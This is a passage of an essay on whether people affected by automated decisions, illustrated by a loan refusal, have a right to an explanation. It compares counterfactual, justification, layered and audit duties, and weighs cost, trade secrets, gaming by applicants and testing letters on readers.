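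People may need reasons as well as evidence of wrongdoing, even though evidence is easier to provide. Kyle Behm, the job applicant with bipolar disorder, learned from a friend that he had scored "red" on a personality test, and his father, a retired lawyer, used this to file a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh doubts that most people in Behm's position would have known what to do with the score. Similarly, someone who loses a job offer over a poor credit score may not realise that the employer treats the score as a sign of trustworthiness, or that this inference is doubtful.

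People can sometimes find an error in their own case if they know the general rule behind the decision. The Australian government estimated welfare recipients' fortnightly income by spreading their annual earnings evenly over the year. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in six months of seasonal work and claimed benefits for the other six. The government would assume they had earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including the fortnights when they earned nothing, and could demand the benefits back. Vredenburgh reports that once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct such mistakes without an explanation of their own case.

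Cordasco and Véliz object that requiring detailed explanations would systematically make decisions worse, so the interest in self-advocacy cannot by itself support a general right to such explanations. For example, a lender might abandon an accurate model that it could not explain, and then refuse loans to people who would have repaid. Where Cordasco and Véliz think people should get a detailed explanation, they base this on legality, fairness and trust rather than self-advocacy.

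The objection is weaker against Vredenburgh's own proposal, under which organisations could keep a complex model and would only have to give a high-level description of its rules. She accepts that this description may be only approximately true. That could be a problem in court, because the CJEU requires an account of the procedure "actually applied".

As Huang and Grote describe *The Right to Justification* (2025), Dishaw thinks that the right needs a more basic foundation than self-advocacy. Dishaw also holds that justifying an algorithmic decision requires giving the reasons for that particular decision. A lender that defended its formula in general would then still owe a rejected applicant a reason for that refusal.

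### Power and consideration

Lazar, in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, instead bases the duty on power. He argues that AI systems let some people control the prospects of many others, and that good aims are usually not enough to justify such power. Those who hold it must also follow proper procedures and have the community's authorisation. Members of the community must be able to tell whether these conditions are met, and they can't do so unless the powerful explain themselves.

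On this view, the lender owes its explanation to the political community, so the duty would remain even if no applicant asked for one. The argument is stronger when power is concentrated. Lazar points out that the head of the company behind COMPAS could affect bail decisions in dozens of jurisdictions by telling the engineers to adopt a different understanding of fairness. A credit agency whose scores most banks use could similarly affect lending decisions at all of those banks by deciding to count job tenure.

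Lazar exempts some decisions that belong to the decision-maker alone, such as certain gifts and personal relationships. A lender could argue that decisions about its own money also qualify, but a bank's credit decisions are hard to compare with gifts or personal relationships. A more serious objection to Lazar's argument is that a trusted regulator might inspect the formula on the public's behalf. People could then know that the lender was using its power properly without any applicant receiving a reason. Lazar's argument therefore supports public information and oversight more clearly than it supports letters explaining decisions to individual applicants.

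*What We Owe to Decision-Subjects* (Grant, Behrends and Basl, 2023) starts from the relationship between the decision-maker and the person affected. It argues that decision-makers owe people duties of consideration, which govern both what decision-makers believe and how they act, and that automated systems sometimes violate these duties. For instance, a lender that relies on a score it does not understand may not be able to tell whether it has good reason to doubt a particular applicant.

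A lender could consider an application carefully and say nothing about it, so a duty to consider people properly implies a duty to explain only if people are also entitled to evidence that someone considered them. A letter that states the facts the lender used and invites corrections would provide some evidence.

### Planning and correcting mistakes

The argument for recourse is that people need to plan years ahead, and cannot if institutions block their plans for reasons they can neither foresee nor change. A refused applicant who learns that a debt of €2,500 would have been low enough can start paying down what they owe.

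In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk warns that this kind of advice also gives organisations power over people. She imagines a child protection system that tells parents to move house, stop drinking or get mental health treatment if they want their child back. They would have little choice but to obey, even if the advice made no sense to them. The advice would also make the parents responsible for the result and discourage them from questioning the system. A lender's advice is usually less intrusive, but an applicant who has spent three years in a bad job might stay for three more after reading that six years would have been enough to get the loan.

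The case for error correction needs fewer assumptions. Lenders make mistakes, and applicants know some of the facts that would reveal them. Huang and Grote add that the two sides' interests conflict, since an organisation that admits an error may lose trust or face legal claims. This conflict is a reason not to let the organisation choose what to disclose.

Correcting errors doesn't always require an explanation, though. Asking applicants to confirm the figures on file would catch the error in the recorded debt, but it wouldn't help an applicant with large savings, who may not know that the formula ignores savings.

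### Is there a right at all?

In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue that in most cases people have no such right. They consider explanations of a single bureaucratic decision, explanations based on the idea that public rules must be justifiable to citizens, and explanations of a whole automated system. In their view, a right to each of these is superfluous, impossible to satisfy or not the best way to achieve its purpose. They accept that an explanation is sometimes the only way to catch an unjustified decision, but think such cases are too rare and scattered to support a right.

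Even rare errors can affect many people. If bad data leads to a wrong refusal for one applicant in 200, a lender with 100,000 applications a year wrongly refuses 500 people. Karlan and Kugelberg could reply, probably rightly, that asking applicants to confirm their data would catch most of these errors. Their case is weaker for overlooked facts and unreasonable rules, because people can't challenge these without knowing what the lender took into account.

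Karlan and Kugelberg also object to holding automated decisions to a higher standard than similar areas of social policy and science. This is a fair criticism of the GDPR, whose duty to explain mainly covers fully automated decisions. It is a weak objection to Vredenburgh's argument, which applies equally to human bureaucracies, and to American credit law, which requires reasons for every refusal.

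Other critics would rely on experts. According to Huang and Grote, Taylor doubts that algorithmic explanations always capture what made the difference to a decision, and would instead assess a system's effects on society (*Explanation and the Right to Explanation*). Grote and Paulo would have independent institutions establish that a system is safe, much as regulators do for medicines. Huang and Grote object that these proposals give individuals no role.

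### Four possible duties

Wachter and colleagues favour counterfactuals. A duty to provide them would cost most lenders less than any of the other three duties, but it would let lenders choose which true counterfactual to send.

Górski would require a justification. He distinguishes how someone reaches a decision from how they defend it. A judge must give the facts, the relevant law and an argument that connects them to the result, but isn't expected to describe their brain activity. A judge who relies on an expert also cannot say only that the expert decided. Górski thinks a bank that relies on a credit score should meet a similar standard.

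He warns that telling a customer that income has a weight of 50% across all applicants may mislead them if credit history decided their own case. Górski points to European guidelines under which an organisation should explain which kinds of data it uses, why they are relevant and how it uses them to reach a decision. Kolarova and Schmude likewise want people subject to a decision to receive justifications as well as descriptions.

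A reasonable justification may have nothing to do with the actual decision. Suppose a bank's complex model rejected an applicant because of their postcode, and an employee then wrote a letter citing debt and job tenure. The letter could be persuasive but wrong about why the applicant was rejected. The applicant has no way to check the bank's reasons against the model, whereas a party to a court case can appeal if the judge's stated reasons don't support the result.

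Explanation software doesn't solve this problem. *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* argues that it doesn't reveal a model's reasons, partly because anyone who gives reasons must be able to answer questions about whether the decision was right. The lender's staff can answer such questions about the formula they chose, so a faithful account of the decision should come with a justification. Górski's broad reading of the right includes both, but he would leave formulas and numerical weights out of the customer's letter.

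*Accuracy is not all you need!* (2026) suggests instead that organisations avoid AI systems that largely replace human decision-making and leave people only to check the results. A person who made a decision with some help from AI could explain it even if the AI was opaque. But people can misreport their own reasons, and this approach may suit a court or a welfare office better than a lender with thousands of small applications.

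Data protection scholars Kaminski and Malgieri propose layered explanations that connect information about the individual decision with information about the whole system. Strandburg observes in *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automatic Decision Tools* (2019) that the debate has focused mainly on the people subject to decisions, and that some scholars criticise this focus and emphasise accountability to the public.

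The public layer should follow Pamuk's proposal that organisations justify the system as a whole, including how it distributes benefits and burdens, against standards set through politics. It should not be a mass of technical documents, which she argues give more power to AI experts from private companies than to citizens or officials. The lender would have to say whether its formula disadvantages women and, if so, why it considers this acceptable.

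In 2017, Edwards and Veale argued in *Slave to the Algorithm?* that a right to an explanation is probably the wrong remedy. They worry that individual rights create an illusion of control, because most people lack the time and expertise to use them. They place more hope in other parts of the GDPR, such as certification and impact assessments done before an organisation uses a system. Few people request explanations, and many who do receive poor replies, which supports Edwards and Veale's concern.

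### The duties applied to the loan

| Duty | What the lender provides |
|---|---|
| Counterfactual | A letter saying that an income of €55,000 would have been enough |
| Justification | A letter saying that the applicant owes €10,000 and has been in the job for three years, that debt leaves less money for repayments, and that a steady job makes repayment more likely |
| Layers | A letter with the three figures, the score, the pass mark, the reasons for each factor and several counterfactuals, plus a public report on how the formula affects different groups |
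| Audit | Nothing for the applicant, but the formula, files and repayment records for a regulator |

The next table compares these versions on five tests. The entries are judgements, not experimental results, and a different letter could do better or worse.

| Duty | Can the applicant understand it? | Find the wrong debt? | Judge whether the rule is acceptable? | Contest the refusal? | Act to get a loan later? |
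|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | Yes | No, because it concerns income | No | Hardly | Yes, if little else changes |
| Justification | Yes | Yes, because it states the debt | Partly | Yes | Partly, because it gives no amounts |
| Layers | The letter, yes; the report, perhaps with help | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Audit | Not applicable | No | No, but the regulator can | Only through the regulator | No |

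The justification doesn't hold for the women in the earlier example, who repay as reliably as men despite their shorter job tenure. Most readers would probably accept it anyway, because it seems to explain why job tenure counts. An applicant who had taken time out to raise children could guess that it didn't apply to her, but she couldn't show that the rule was wrong for women generally without the evidence in the public report.

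An audit would find the same problem without applicants' help. In hiring, American regulators treat a group's success rate as a warning sign if it is less than 80% of the highest group's rate. If a lender approved 60% of men and 45% of women, the ratio would be 75%, and a regulator applying that standard would ask why. But the wrong debt would hardly affect these figures, because it is in only one file.

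The layered duty does best because it combines the others, but it also requires the longest explanation. People in the FCA's experiment often missed incorrect data when they had more information to read. The letter should therefore start with the figures on file and directly ask the recipient to check them, and the public report should be a separate document.

None of the duties achieves much without a working appeal, since, as Vredenburgh points out, people can't overturn a decision with an explanation alone.

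### Cost, secrecy and gaming

Vredenburgh takes the cost objection seriously because it seems to leave no good option. A simple explanation may omit what people need, while a detailed one may be too hard for non-experts to use. Tailoring each explanation to its reader would solve this but would be very expensive.

She proposes combining simple descriptions of the rules with free expert help. When Indiana automated its welfare system, people received notices of "failure to cooperate" and had nobody to ask which document or signature was missing. Before that, a caseworker would have told them. An adviser who sees many cases can also notice a pattern that no single applicant could, such as a series of refusals to women returning from parental leave.

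The cost depends on how many people ask. If a lender refuses 10,000 applicants and 500 each need half an hour with an adviser who costs €40 an hour, the total is €10,000, or €1 per refusal. A welfare office would pay far more per refusal if most of its clients needed help. Vredenburgh sees no right to an explanation when little is at stake. When a decision imposes serious harm or withholds something people are entitled to, she would forbid opaque systems that give people no chance to learn how to meet the rules.

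Trade secrets conflict less with good explanations than companies suggest. Górski argues that even the full source code would not tell customers what to do, so they lose little if a company withholds it. A lender can say that it counts job tenure, and why, without revealing how many points it gives. Simple formulas are an exception, because someone could reconstruct them from a few counterfactuals. In that case, the regulator or court would have to weigh the secret against the applicant's interest, as the CJEU already requires. Trade secrecy is also a poor reason to withhold information from regulators, who can examine it in confidence.

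People may also game a rule once they know it. An applicant who pays off €7,500 of debt gains 30 points and becomes a safer borrower, but one who moves the same debt into a relative's name gains 30 points without becoming any more likely to repay. Vredenburgh suggests telling people what causes good results, so that they improve those things and not just the measures that stand in for them. That won't stop someone determined to cheat, and the lender would still have to check who owes the debt.

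Huang and Grote also worry that privileged people are better placed to exploit what they learn, which could increase inequality. But secrecy can also favour privileged people, since they are more likely to know someone who works in a bank or be able to afford advice. If lenders gave everyone the same clear information and free help, that advantage would probably shrink.

### Should the law aim at perceived fairness?

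A legislator could go further and require explanations that people consider fair. One argument for this is that people may comply more readily with an authority whose decisions seem fair to them, because the workplace studies found that explanations affect cooperation and retaliation as well as fairness ratings. Compliance matters particularly for public authorities, which can't function well if everyone disputes every decision.

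Dignity is another reason to consider perceived fairness. A person who receives a curt or incomprehensible refusal may feel that nobody took them seriously, and a questionnaire can detect this when a legal checklist would not. Lazar makes a related argument that a relationship consists partly in how the people in it understand it, so people who can't tell whether others are treating them as equals don't have an equal relationship. But this supports giving people the means to judge how an organisation treats them, which is different from making them feel well treated. Lazar says that merely feeling that you understand isn't enough.

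The main objection to a legal target for perceived fairness is that it would reward soothing texts. Suppose the law required refusal letters to score at least 3.5 out of 5 for perceived fairness. A lender tests one letter that mentions only income and scores 3.7, and another that also discloses job tenure and scores 3.2. Only the evasive letter would be lawful. If it also led to fewer complaints, the lender would correct fewer of its mistakes, yet the rating and the complaint figures would both look like improvements.

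Public opinion is also an unreliable standard for what a lender may do. About a third of participants in the experiment on reoffending did not think it unfair to use race to make predictions. Others might object to a factor that makes the system fairer, such as the correction for women's shorter job tenure. A legal target would give organisations a reason to follow such views even when mistaken.

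Regulators could still collect fairness ratings without making them the legal target. A low score for informational fairness might mean that nobody can follow the letter, and a low score for interpersonal fairness might mean that it is insulting. The regulator could then read the letter and decide whether it needs changing. Regulators should not treat a high score as proof of compliance.

### Testing explanations on readers

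The law could take a middle position and require tests of what an explanation enables people to do. EU law already does something similar for medicines, where companies must consult patients to make sure the package leaflet is legible, clear and easy to use. A lender could test its letters on people who resemble its applicants.

Each reader would get a sheet of true facts about an imaginary applicant, along with the lender's letter. For half the readers, the letter would rely on a wrong figure that had changed the result. Everyone would then decide whether to challenge the refusal. The results might look like this:

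| Letter | Challenged a wrong refusal | Challenged a correct refusal | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives only the income counterfactual | 12% | 10% | 2 points |
| Urges everyone to complain, but gives no details | 80% | 78% | 2 points |
| Gives the figures, the rule and several counterfactuals | 70% | 15% | 55 points |

These invented numbers show why the test needs both groups. The letter that urges everyone to complain leads people to challenge the largest number of wrong refusals, but it doesn't help them recognise which refusals are wrong. The difference between the groups works much like D, which measures whether people can tell a fair system from an unfair one.

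Readers would also answer questions about what the letter means. Would the applicant have succeeded with €5,000 less debt? The correct answer is no, because the score would have been 390. Does the letter show that the formula treats men and women equally? The correct answer is that the reader can't tell. The second question matters because people often infer too much from true explanations. If the letter included a warning like those on the Explanation Cards that Günther and colleagues propose, the answers would show whether readers had understood it.

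Lenders would learn to write for the test, but this is less harmful than writing for a fairness rating, because a letter that reliably helps readers find mistakes serves the law's purpose. The regulator would have to vary the mistakes used in the test and keep them secret, or lenders might display the debt figure prominently and hide everything else. It should also report results separately for people who read less well or know little about AI, since the average could be good even if the letter doesn't help them.

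Testing has limits. Readers who are paid to check an imaginary file may be more careful than a disappointed applicant, or less careful because they have nothing to lose. A letter might also help people find one kind of mistake but not another, as happened in the FCA's experiment, so a regulator would have to decide how much each kind matters. Even a perfect result would not show that the lender should count job tenure. To settle that, someone would need the evidence about groups and the authority to act on it.

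The cost should be manageable for a large lender. Paying 400 readers €10 each comes to €4,000, or 40 cents per refusal for a lender that refuses 10,000 people a year. A lender that refuses only 100 would pay €40 per refusal, so small lenders would need a model letter that the regulator had already tested.
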